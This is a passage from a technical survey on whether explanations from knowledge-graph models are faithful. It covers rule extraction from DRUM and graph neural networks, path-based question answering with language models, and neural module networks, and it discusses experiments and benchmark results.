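On 12 benchmark datasets with four prediction thresholds each, the rules extracted in this safe setting derived less than 7 percent of the facts that DRUM predicted, and in five of the 48 combinations they derived none. DRUM must reach the remaining predictions by adding up pieces of evidence that would not be enough individually, which a list of separate rules cannot express. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) had already shown that rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete.

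### Rules that count

Datalog can count if its rules may require two entities to be different. For Alice, the faithful rule is

$$\text{diagnose}(x,y)\leftarrow \text{contact}(x,z_1)\wedge\text{diagnose}(z_1,y)\wedge\text{contact}(x,z_2)\wedge\text{diagnose}(z_2,y)\wedge z_1\neq z_2$$

Wang and colleagues prove that every DRUM model has a faithful program made of rules like this one, and give an algorithm that finds it. Alice might meet any number of flu patients, but the rules only need to count a limited number of them. If each path of some kind adds $\varphi$ to the score, then $\lfloor\beta/\varphi\rfloor+1$ such paths are always enough to exceed the threshold $\beta$. For Alice, that is $\lfloor 1.5/1\rfloor+1=2$ paths.

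Paths of different kinds also add up. If a contact and a fever each contributed 0.8, one of each would exceed 1.5, and the program would need a rule for that combination as well. The algorithm therefore goes through every combination of counts. A family graph with 12 relations, each usable in both directions, has 24 kinds of one-step path and 576 kinds of two-step path. Even if the algorithm only had to consider whether each kind was present, it would have to go through $2^{600}$ combinations, or more than $10^{180}$, for each predicted relation. The bound on the running time contains the term $\omega^{(2\delta)^{L+1}}$, where $\delta$ is the number of relations and $\omega$ is the highest count needed.

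Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by seeking completeness only for a fixed dataset. They list the paths behind each predicted fact and write a counting rule from them. The rules are sound for the model on any dataset and derive all its predictions on the fixed one. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. But new data may require new rules, and the rules can contain so many conditions that people struggle to read them.

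### Simpler models with exact rules

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues changed the model itself, replacing some of DRUM's sums with maximums so that a hundred paths of one kind have no more effect than one. SMDRUM takes the maximum within each of the $N$ products but still adds the products together, so a prediction can combine up to $N$ paths. MMDRUM also takes the maximum over the products, so a single path decides each prediction. The extraction procedure for MMDRUM therefore only has to list the rules whose confidence exceeds $\beta$, and the result is provably faithful.

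The table gives F1 scores from their experiments with $N=3$ and rules of up to two steps. Each figure except Family's is the average over four versions of the dataset.

| Model | Exact rules | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | WN18RR | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | Counting rules, usually too many to extract | 53.9 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 89.4 |
| SMDRUM | Combinations of up to three paths, exponential time | 52.7 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 90.1 |
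| MMDRUM | Single paths, under three minutes | 52.7 | 60.6 | 56.7 | 93.1 |

How much performance a model loses in exchange for exact rules depends heavily on the data. On Family, the simplest model did best, and some of the additional rules from SMDRUM looked like overfitting. On WN18RR, which records relations between word meanings, MMDRUM lost 10 points, mostly because of false predictions. On the first version of the dataset, precision fell from 93.6 to 68.2 percent while recall rose from 62.2 to 68.6. One would expect this from a model that cannot require a second piece of evidence. MMDRUM can't learn the rule that someone who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen, because that rule needs two paths. The gap on NELL-995 comes almost entirely from one of the four versions.

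Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, also blame path counting for the difficulty of extracting correct rules from Neural-LP and DRUM. Their model limits counting by keeping the scores of candidate entities between 0 and 1, and it can learn rules with branches and cycles. Extraction still generally reduces performance somewhat, because a trained model may blend several relations in one place. One extracted rule for "niece" contains the condition "aunt or uncle", followed by one that only an uncle can meet.

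### Accurate graph networks without a sound rule

DRUM's weights are never negative, but most *graph neural networks* allow negative weights. These networks give each entity a list of numbers and update it in layers by adding weighted numbers from its neighbours, with separate weights for each relation. R-GCN is a widely used example for knowledge graphs. A negative weight means that a new fact can lower a score and cancel a prediction, which cannot happen in Datalog because it has no "not".

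Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) show in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* how to prove that a trained network has no sound rule for a given output. They look for a type of neighbour that lowers the output's score without limit as more are added. If there is one, then for any rule with that output, adding enough of these neighbours to the smallest graph to which the rule applies brings the score below the threshold. The rule still derives the fact but the network no longer predicts it, so the rule is unsound.

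Morris and colleagues found no sound rules for any output of the R-GCNs they trained in the standard way, even on datasets they had built from rules as simple as "if $R(x,y)$ then $S(x,y)$". On one of these datasets, R-GCN reached 99.66 percent accuracy without a single sound rule, and they conclude that high accuracy is doubtful evidence that such a model has learned the pattern.

The result is less damning than it sounds because soundness is a strict standard. A network might add 3 to a score when a rule's condition holds, subtract 0.01 for each neighbour of some type, and predict the fact if the total is at least 1. It would follow the rule for every entity with up to 200 such neighbours and break it at 201. If no entity in the real graph has that many, the network will never break the rule in practice. The proof shows that a counterexample exists, but not how large or realistic it is.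 Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. Their version of R-GCN also adds up the neighbours' contributions but doesn't divide the total by the number of neighbours, whereas some versions do.

They then changed the training so that the network could have sound rules. In the mildest change, they set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero after each round of training, until new facts could no longer lower more than a chosen share of the outputs. In the strictest, they set all negative weights to zero, which makes the network *monotonic*, meaning that adding facts never removes a prediction. The first three columns of figures are for a dataset in which some of the underlying patterns have exceptions, such as "if $R(x,y)$ and not $S(y,z)$, then $T(x,y)$".

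| Training | Outputs with no sound rule | Exception-free rules recovered as sound | Accuracy | Accuracy on NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard R-GCN | 100% | 0% | 89.0% | 60.4% |
| Small weights removed, more than 0% of outputs protected | 91% | 0% | 79.5% | 61.2% |
| More than 25% protected | 73% | 8% | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| More than 50% protected | 45% | 30% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| All negative weights removed | 0% | 52% | 66.9% | 91.9% |

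Where the data contain exceptions, increasing the number of sound rules lowers accuracy, because a monotonic network cannot represent "not". On NELL, a standard benchmark, accuracy rose instead. Part of that rise may come from how the researchers chose the prediction threshold, since they could use few of the validation examples to set it. On datasets built only from exception-free rules, the monotonic networks were at least about as accurate as R-GCN.

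### Monotonic networks since 2025

Checking a rule for soundness takes very little work in a monotonic network. Testing the rule "if $P(x,y)$ and $U(x)$ then $Q(x,y)$" means building a graph from just those two conditions, running the network on it, and seeing whether it predicts $Q$. A second run covers the case where $x$ and $y$ are the same entity. Any larger graph to which the rule applies contains one of these two graphs, and the additional facts cannot lower the score for $Q$.

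Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extended rule extraction to networks that can predict a link between any two entities. These networks compute a list of numbers for each entity, then pass the two lists to a scoring function. They proved that several classes of monotonic network have an equivalent Datalog program, with inequalities where the network adds up values from an entity's neighbours. In the experiments, they checked only rules with one or two conditions, because searching all the candidates quickly becomes infeasible. Accuracy dropped by around 5 points on most of the rule-based datasets and rose on most of the standard benchmarks.

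The theory revealed a flaw that accuracy figures would not show. Suppose a network of this type that takes the maximum over neighbours follows the rule "$x$ is the uncle of $y$ if $x$ is the brother of some $z$ who is a parent of $y$". Then it must also follow a cruder rule, such as "$x$ is the uncle of $y$ if $x$ is someone's brother and $y$ has a parent". The network computes the numbers for $x$ and $y$ separately, so it can't check that $x$'s sibling is $y$'s parent.

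The number of sound rules is a poor measure of quality. For one monotonic model on NELL, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound. The model had 100 percent recall but only 52 percent precision, because it predicted almost everything.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average over neighbours, a common default. Some of these networks, even with no negative weights, have no equivalent program in first-order logic, which allows conditions with "not" and "every" that Datalog rules do not. For example, a network can predict a property when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it, a condition that first-order logic cannot express.

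Averaging also restricts which simple rules can be sound. Suppose a rule predicts something about a person because one neighbour is a professor. Adding enough neighbours who are not professors can bring the average arbitrarily close to zero, so the rule is sound only if the network would have made the same prediction without the professor. This leaves only rules about an entity's own properties and about whether it has any neighbour of a given type. On a dataset built entirely from symmetry rules, the restricted network was 100 percent accurate but had almost no sound rules.

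On a dataset about universities, Morris and Horrocks found a sound rule with no conditions, which classifies everything as a publication. The network had learned it because publications in that dataset have no incoming links. Average accuracy, which fell from 97.1 to 91.5 percent when the weights were restricted, does not reveal this error. Finding such rules may be the best argument for sound extraction.

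A sound rule that lists everything within reach of the entity can explain any single prediction. These rules had 25 conditions on average on the university data, or 11 when the procedure tried simpler rules first. Such a rule guarantees the same prediction for any entity with the same surroundings, but it doesn't show which of the listed facts mattered.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract rules from SGCs, a simpler type of graph network. For each entity, they find a minimal set of features that is enough to preserve the predicted class, then train decision trees on these sets and turn the trees into rules. They report compact rules with high fidelity on benchmark datasets, but the rules could still disagree with the model on other graphs.

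### What equivalent rules leave open

If a rule set is equivalent to a model, applying the rules after adding or deleting any input facts gives the model's prediction for the changed input. Intervention tests on the input can only sample such changes, so equivalence is the stronger result in this respect.

Rules can be equivalent to a model in their predictions without showing how the model computes them. For example, a model might add 1 to Alice's flu score if she has had contact with a patient and 5 if she has a positive test, and predict flu when the total is at least 1. The equivalent rules are "flu if contact" and "flu if positive test". If Alice has both, both rules apply, but they don't show that the test contributed five sixths of her score. A model with the two weights swapped has the same rules. The soundness check for monotonic networks has the same limit, because it runs the network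 on small graphs and uses only the predictions.

This matters most to someone who wants to repair a model. Deleting "everything is a publication" from the list of rules doesn't change the network, and the rule doesn't show which weights to adjust. A user who needs a record of the actual computation can more simply run the equivalent rules in place of the network. The predictions stay the same by definition, and the printed derivation is the one that produced them. This is practical today for MMDRUM, but for most DRUM models the set of rules would be too large to write down.

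## Question answering over knowledge-graph paths

Graph-completion models work only from the facts in a graph. A question-answering system also receives a question in ordinary language, which it reads with a neural network already trained on large amounts of text. That training gives the system a second source for the answer, but the explanation it shows is usually a path through the graph. The formal guarantees available for some extracted rules do not apply to such a path.

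### Two encoders and one highlighted path

In the older design, common around 2020, the system scores each option of a multiple-choice question separately. Suppose the question asks where a child spends the morning and one option is "classroom". A text encoder turns the question and the option into a list of numbers, $h_{\text{text}}$. The system also finds the entities they mention, here "child" and "classroom", and collects the links between them from the knowledge graph. A graph encoder turns these links into a second list, $h_{\text{graph}}$, and a classifier $f$ scores the option from both:

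$$S=f(h_{\text{text}},\,h_{\text{graph}})$$

The option with the highest score becomes the answer. Many graph encoders use attention to weight and combine several paths, and the path with the most weight serves as the explanation. For "classroom", the explanation might be the path "child, at location, classroom".

The highlighted path could be irrelevant to the answer for two reasons. Its attention weight may not reflect its effect on $h_{\text{graph}}$, a doubt that earlier experiments had raised about attention in general. The classifier may also bypass the graph by relying only on $h_{\text{text}}$.

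Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether such systems need a sensible graph. They trained each system on the true graph, froze it so that it could not adapt, and then changed every link. The table shows the accuracy of one system, MHGRN, on two sets of commonsense questions.

| Graph at test time | What happens to the links | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
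|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | Nothing | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relation swapping | Pairs of links trade their relations | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Relation replacement | Each link gets the least plausible relation | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Edge rewiring | Each link leads to an entity that was not a neighbour | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| Edge deletion | All but ten links disappear | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Learned replacement | A trained program picks implausible relations that keep the answers right | 67.7% | 55.5% |
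| No graph | Text-only system | 62.0% | 53.4% |

On OpenBookQA, the scrambled graphs work almost as well as the true one. Deleting all but ten links in the whole graph lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though hardly any question can have had a path left for MHGRN to reason over. Replacing $h_{\text{graph}}$ with zeros still gave 66.4 percent accuracy. So most of the six-point lead over the text-only system can't come from facts that MHGRN looks up when it answers. Perhaps training with a second encoder changed how the system processes the text.

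On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, simple scrambling wipes out the whole benefit of the graph, so MHGRN does depend on the links. Learned replacement preserves 2.1 of the 3.8 points of benefit, even though the average plausibility of the links drops from 0.94 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the program that chose the replacements received a reward for keeping the frozen system's predictions close to the right answers. Its success shows that a nonsensical graph can lead to many of the same answers, not that the relations are irrelevant. One explanation is that a relation carries some signal for the network that has little to do with the relation's name, much as "5" could stand for an image of a 4 in digit addition.

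Raman and colleagues also asked three people to judge the explanations. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took the path with the most attention for each answer option. The raters judged whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and option.

| Paths from | Makes sense, OpenBookQA | Relevant, OpenBookQA | Makes sense, CommonsenseQA | Relevant, CommonsenseQA |
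|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Learned replacement | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

All scores are out of 1. The sample was small and the raters agreed only slightly, so the differences between the rows mean little. The low relevance scores are harder to dismiss. Raters saw almost no connection between the paths and the questions, even with the true graph and a correct answer. The paths therefore lacked the plausibility that most unfaithful explanations have.

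The same study tested recommender systems, which use a graph of items to predict what a user will like. On MovieLens-20M, a collection of film ratings, RippleNet scored 97.46 both with the true graph and after the relations were swapped among all the links. The score is the percent chance that the system ranks a film the user chose above one the user didn't. It fell to 93.42 when the links led to the wrong entities, and to 90.22 when nearly all the links were removed, slightly below the 91.30 of a system without a graph. RippleNet's accuracy therefore depended on which entities were linked, but not on how the links were labeled. An explanation such as "because it has the same director" would name a relation that the system may not have distinguished from any other.

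These experiments are better evidence about a class of explanations than about any one path. Accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change. For example, two sets of answers that are each 68 percent correct might both be right on as few as 36 percent of the questions. MHGRN may also have used the highlighted path for only some of the questions. To test one explanation, an experimenter would have to remove only the highlighted path and compare the effect with that of removing a path that got little attention.

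### Counting links instead of following paths

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, investigated what these systems take from the graph if they don't follow paths as a person would. They retrained three systems, including MHGRN, with a method that shrinks unneeded weights to zero, to see which parts could be removed. The numbers that represent individual entities were dispensable in all three. In QA-GNN, the system they examined most closely, the part that encodes types of link was hard to remove.

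They then built a much simpler graph component, the Graph Soft Counter. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the relation type and the kind of entity at each end, such as whether the entity comes from the question or the option. It sums these numbers along the links in two rounds and adds the total to a score from the text encoder. All the systems in the table use the same text encoder, RoBERTa-large.

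| System | Trained weights in the graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | – | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

An even cruder version counted how often each type of link occurred and passed the counts to a small network. Using only single links, it reached 73.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, about as good as QA-GNN. The soft counter also did best with only the entities mentioned in the question and the answer option, without the intermediate entities that longer paths need.

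This shows that these two benchmarks don't require a system to follow a chain of facts, but it doesn't prove that the larger systems merely count. The pruning results make that more likely, though Wang and colleagues say only that existing systems "may" do no more than count. The text-only system's score on OpenBookQA varied by 2.4 points either way between training runs, so small differences on that dataset are probably noise.

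The counter's trace is partly faithful. The numbers on the links add up to the graph score, and a user can print them. But the counter never receives the entities' names, so it gives the link "child, at location, classroom" the same number as any other "at location" link between a question entity and an option entity. The names matter only earlier, when the system selects which links to collect. The trace also omits the text score. If two options differ by 3 points on text and by 0.5 on the graph, the printed links explain only the smaller difference, and the text score determines the answer.

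### Language models restricted to real paths

Newer systems have a language model write the path. Without constraints, the model may invent links. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that makes this impossible.

One of their examples is the question "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?", about an American football player. The system finds Russell in the graph and collects every path of up to two steps that starts there. It writes each path as a sentence and stores the sentences in a *prefix tree*, a structure that shows which pieces of text can come next after any given beginning. The language model then writes a path piece by piece. For each possible next piece $w_i$, the system multiplies the model's probability by a factor $C$:

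$$P(w_i\mid q,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\times C(w_1,\dots,w_i)$$

Here $q$ is the question, and $C$ is 1 if the text so far is the beginning of a stored path and 0 otherwise. After "JaMarcus Russell, place of birth", the model can write "Mobile", because the graph contains that fact, but not "Tampa". When the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a proposed answer. The system produces ten such paths with proposed answers and gives them all to a second, more general language model, which writes the final answer.

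Luo and colleagues define a "faithful reasoning ratio" as the share of correct answers whose path exists in the graph, and they report a ratio of 100 percent on two question sets, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. The ratio has to be 100 percent because the system can only write paths that exist in the graph. The paths are therefore grounded in this report's sense, but the ratio doesn't establish whether they caused the answers.

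The experiment without the restriction is more informative. On CWQ, the share of grounded paths fell to 48.1 percent, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. Luo and colleagues conclude that unrestricted reasoning can't be trusted even when the answer is right. But if the model gets about as many questions right when roughly half of its paths are not in the graph, then those correct answers did not depend on a real path. On WebQSP, the restriction improved both the paths and the answers, so the paths may affect the answers more there. A path missing from the graph may still be true, because the graph is incomplete.

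In the Russell example, the unrestricted model wrote that he was born in Tampa and then answered "Mobile, Alabama". This was in effect the first loan test, since the stated step was wrong and the answer didn't follow it. With the restriction in place, the path ends in Mobile and the answer is Mobile, so the derivation looks sound. But the model presumably still has the information that led it to answer "Mobile" despite the wrong path, and in Luo and colleagues' formula the probability of the answer depends on the question as well as the path.

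The second language model is another way for the system to bypass the paths. It receives the question, ten paths and ten proposed answers, but it can also draw on what it has learned from text. It raised the F1 score on CWQ from 39.4 to 60.9, so much of the system's performance comes from a step after the grounded paths. ChatGPT, one of the models used for this step, gave at least one correct answer to 83.5 percent of the WebQSP questions without the graph when it compared several of its own attempts. The full system reached 92.6 percent.

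The stored paths have at most two steps, but the system still achieved an F1 score of 43.8 on CWQ questions that need three or more. Assuming this test used the standard setting, the printed paths for those questions can't contain the whole derivation.

### Paths chosen to fit the answer

A grounded path can also fail to support the answer. When the restricted system was asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, it printed a path from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Each link is in the graph and the answer is correct, but the path is not valid reasoning. The same two steps lead from Ferguson back to himself, since he is also Thomas's parent, and having a child together doesn't make two people married. A reader who accepts the path has probably filled in the missing step, and the language model may have done so too.

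The training data encourage paths like this. Luo and colleagues trained the model to write the shortest paths in the graph from an entity in the question to the known answer. For WebQSP, this produced 28,307 examples from 2,826 questions, or about ten per question. Ten different paths are unlikely to all be the reason for the same answer. The model learns to write a path that ends at the correct answer, whether or not the path has much to do with the question.

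Other systems do much the same. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a path as reliable if it connects the question's entity to the known answer, and also trains on the shortest of these paths. In *PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a network scores the entities in the graph, and the system builds its "important reasoning paths" from the highest-scoring ones. Training raises the scores of entities that are correct answers and lowers the scores of all others. The score is therefore a prediction of the answer, and the system selects paths that lead towards the predicted answer.

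Liu and colleagues illustrate their aim with a question about Amazon's competitors. One path connects Amazon to Walmart because both invest in retail, and another because both are partners of Google. They prefer the first because it suggests competition, whereas the second might suggest cooperation. That preference makes sense for writing an explanation, but both paths end at Walmart, so a system that had already chosen Walmart could print the more convincing path, and a reader couldn't tell that the path was picked afterwards.

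Training on paths to known answers does not prove that a model works backwards from an answer when it meets a new question, because it must write the path first and is not given the answer. But it can still work backwards if it can produce the answer itself, as current models often can. In *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 84.6 percent of a set of CommonsenseQA questions without a graph. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, correctly answered 39.1 percent alone and between 42.1 and 51.5 percent with six methods that retrieve facts from a graph. A path is more likely to have influenced the answer when the model could not have answered without it.

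### Deleting parts of a path

The obvious test is to remove part of the path and see whether the answer changes. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to multiple-choice medical questions. The system finds the shortest path between the medical terms in a question, turns it into a short text, and gives this to a language model as context. It then deletes one entity, relation or whole link at a time and asks the model the question again. It shows the user the element whose removal changed the answer most often.

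This is a real intervention and a better basis for an explanation than attention weights. The paper's main example also shows how hard the result can be to interpret. In it, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because missing kidneys caused a lack of amniotic fluid, and the question is whether doctors call this an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome.

| Change to the path | Answer |
|---|---|
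| None | An association |
| Middle entity deleted (high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs) | A sequence |
| Second relation deleted ("has risk factor") | A sequence |
| Whole second link deleted | An association |

The system shows the user a message saying that the middle entity was the most important condition for answering the question. But the correct answer is "a sequence", so the entity was important because it led the model to a wrong answer. A user would probably read the message as support for that answer. Oddly, deleting a relation changes the answer, but deleting it together with the entities it joins does not. Perhaps the answer changed because the deletion broke the sentence, not because it removed a fact. Deleting an irrelevant phrase of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.

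Of the three kinds of deletion, removing whole links had the largest effect, accounting for 57 of 128 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 37 on another. The counts for the three kinds add up to these totals, so they show how the effects were divided but not how often an answer survived every deletion. That figure would be needed to judge how many paths did not influence the answer.

Balanos and colleagues also found that deletions near the start of a path changed the answer more often. They point out that the start usually comes from the question, which could explain the effect. A language model might also give more weight to the beginning of a text, and it is unclear from these data which explanation is right.

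### Replacing everything except the answer path

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled test of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 125 questions came with database queries that identify the facts leading to the answer, which Canedo calls the answer path. Each prompt contained the answer path and other facts about nearby entities, for a total of 50 facts.

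In one experiment, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced up to about half of the 50 facts with unrelated material. The F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.003. In other experiments, all the facts were unrelated to the question or missing. Canedo used a strict instruction to answer only from the supplied facts and a permissive one that also allowed the model's own knowledge.

| Instruction | Correct facts | Unrelated facts | No facts |
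|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.579 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Permissive | 0.627 | 0.231 | 0.299 |

The two rows' scores in the first column are not comparable, because the instructions also led to different answer formats and the scoring method is sensitive to format. Within each row, the answers depend heavily on whether the answer path is present and very little on the facts around it. This is much stronger evidence of dependence than the older systems provided on OpenBookQA.

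The permissive row also shows the bypass, since models given no facts still scored nearly half of what they scored with correct facts. On the 43 questions of three or more steps, they scored 0.427 with no facts, while the supplied facts contained the answer for only 16. When a model correctly answers one of the other 27 and cites a path, the path can't be the whole reason for its answer.

Under the strict instruction, the models hardly ever gave a right answer without the facts, which suggests that the bypass was closed but does not settle it. A model might still recall the answer, search the 50 facts for one that supports it, and decline to answer if it finds none. It would then be using the fact to decide whether to answer, not to find the answer, and its score would still drop to nearly zero when the fact was removed, as happened here.

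Canedo's experiments also concern the path that the database query identifies, which may differ from the one a model cites. They show that, on average, models need the right facts in the prompt, but not that the facts a model lists for a particular question are the ones it used.

### Citations written after the answer

The strict instruction asks for the answer first and then for the facts the model used. Many retrieval systems also add citations after finishing the answer. A language model generates text in order, so the text of such a citation can't have influenced the answer before it. The cited fact itself might have, because it was in the prompt. The citation is the model's report of what it used, and that report could be wrong even if the fact is true and supports the answer.

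One possible remedy is to reverse the order and ask for the evidence before the answer. When Canedo tried this, the evidence score rose by 0.028 and the F1 score of the answers fell by 0.021. Neither change is large. A model may settle on an answer before it writes anything, so evidence that it writes first can still be chosen to support that answer.

In the JaMarcus Russell example, suppose a model answers "Mobile" and cites the fact that he was born there. The model either took the answer from that fact or produced it from memory and then found the fact. The table shows what each kind of model would do under the strict instruction if an experimenter changed the prompt.

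| Change to the prompt | Model that reads the answer from the fact | Model that remembers the answer and looks for support |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the unrelated facts | Mobile | Mobile |
| Delete the birthplace fact | No answer | No answer |
| Change Mobile to Tampa in the fact | Tampa | Mobile, or no answer |

Only the last change distinguishes between them. Under this instruction, neither deletion, the method of KGRAG-Ex, nor Canedo's replacement of the facts can do so. The evidence on false facts is less direct. Canedo cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which misleading facts in the graph reduced the F1 score of RoG, a forerunner of graph-constrained reasoning, from 70 to 38 percent. This drop shows that false facts can change many answers, but not whether the new answers were the ones the false facts implied. An experimenter would need to check this for each citation.

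Another approach is to make a model's memory useless. The benchmark *HiddenPathQA* (2026) replaces entity names with made-up words in one version of its questions. Models without a graph answered 63.8 to 69.1 percent of the original questions correctly, but only 23.1 to 25.7 percent of the renamed ones. Always choosing option "b" would have given 26.0 percent. All six methods that used a graph did better on the renamed questions than a model reasoning without one, so they must have obtained some information from the graph.

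The benchmark also compares the path each method retrieves with the correct one, with a separate comparison for questions answered correctly. This would expose right answers with wrong paths, which a check for grounding misses. Methods with more accurate paths tended to give more reliable answers, though the two rankings were not identical. Using made-up names tests what a system can do without remembered facts, but once the real names are restored, the same system can answer from memory and still print the same path.

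## Question answering by generated programs and neural modules

A path through a knowledge graph links facts but cannot count or compare them. Other systems answer questions such as "How many balls are red?" by translating the question into a small program and running it on an image, a table or a passage of text. The program for this question would be `count(filter(red, find(ball)))`. It runs from the inside out, so `find` locates the balls, `filter` keeps the red ones, and `count` returns how many are left.

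The program serves as the trace, so a user who sees it knows which steps ran and in what order. Running the program doesn't guarantee that each step did what its name describes, or that the program means the same as the question.

### Programs that run on a list of objects

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried the approach on CLEVR in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. CLEVR is a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes with machine-written questions. One network finds the objects in the image and lists the shape, size, colour, material and position of each. A second network translates the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list.

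In a scene with two red balls, a blue ball and a red cube, `find` returns three objects, `filter` returns two, and the answer is 2. The Python code never receives the image, so for a given program the image can affect the answer only through the list. Changing the blue ball to red in the list changes the answer to 3. This part of the system passes both loan tests, with one exception. When a step receives the wrong kind of input, such as a number where it needs a set of objects, the system picks a random answer from those the last step could give, so a right answer may have no derivation.

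Yi and colleagues trained the question network on 270 example programs, then on questions and answers alone, rewarding every program that returned the right answer. The system answered 99.8 percent of the test questions correctly. Because this reward also reinforces wrong programs that happen to give right answers, they checked the programs too. With 500 example programs, the network recovered the true program for 88 percent of questions, and with 9,000 for nearly all of them. IEP, an earlier system that executes its programs with trained networks, recovered only half with 9,000. Yi and colleagues observed that IEP tended to generate long, wrong programs that still led to the right answer. A wrong program can more easily lead to the right answer in IEP because training adjusts the parts that execute the program as well as the part that generates it.

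### Modules that do not match their names

In *neural module networks* such as IEP, each operation is a small trained network, or module. On photographs, `find` assigns a probability to each box that an object detector has drawn, and `filter` adjusts those probabilities. Trained modules suit photographs and prose, where nobody can list all the relevant attributes in advance. But if training supplies only the final answers, it does not require `find` to locate the right objects.

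In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how far the modules' behavior departs from what their names describe. They gave the networks the correct programs, so any error had to come from the modules. In the image task, NLVR2, the network judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs.

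For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. A box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and its overlap with an expert's box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, but even a perfect module would reach only 0.89 because the detector doesn't propose a box for every object.

| Version of the network | Sentences judged correctly | Module F1 |
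|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` that also handles overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with box labels | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The module network that answered questions most accurately had by far the least accurate modules. Its `count` module received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could do the work of `find` and `filter` itself. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

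The second version of `count` only adds up the probabilities it receives, so training can correct a wrong answer only by changing what the earlier modules select. The design is crude, since 20 boxes with a probability of 5 percent each add up to one object, and two overlapping boxes around one dog count as two. The third version learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes, using fewer than 300 trained weights. Like the second, it has no access to the visual features.

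Two other changes helped. LXMERT, the network underneath the modules, mixes information from the whole sentence into its representation of each word. In one sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas, presumably because the representation of "llamas" included eating and these llamas were not eating. Computing the representation from the relevant word alone fixed this. The researchers also trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on other photographs in which people had labelled the objects. With both changes, F1 rose to 0.47, about half of what is possible. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the flexible `count`, a loss of roughly an eighth of that version's lead over random guessing.

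Some of the remaining gap comes from modules failing to recognize objects rather than from one module performing another's step, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71, but `find[safety pin]`, which looks for a rarer object, scored only 0.05. Subramanian and colleagues also never edited the modules' outputs, so the score doesn't show how much the answer depends on them.

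On text, they used DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Here a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage, and annotators marked the spans $s_1,\dots,s_N$ that it should pick out for 215 questions. The error is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j\in s_i}p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better, but a perfect module doesn't always reach zero. With three correct spans, the best it can do is give each a third of the probability, for an error of $3\ln 3\approx 3.3$. The figures are therefore useful only for comparing networks on the same questions.

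| Version of the network | Answer F1 | Module error |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs and labels for some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparing modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The `extract-answer` module bypasses the other modules and predicts the answer directly from the passage. It is meant for questions whose reasoning can't be expressed with the other modules. Removing it made the other modules more accurate but worsened the final answers. Whenever the network used `extract-answer`, the other modules weren't trained, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally.

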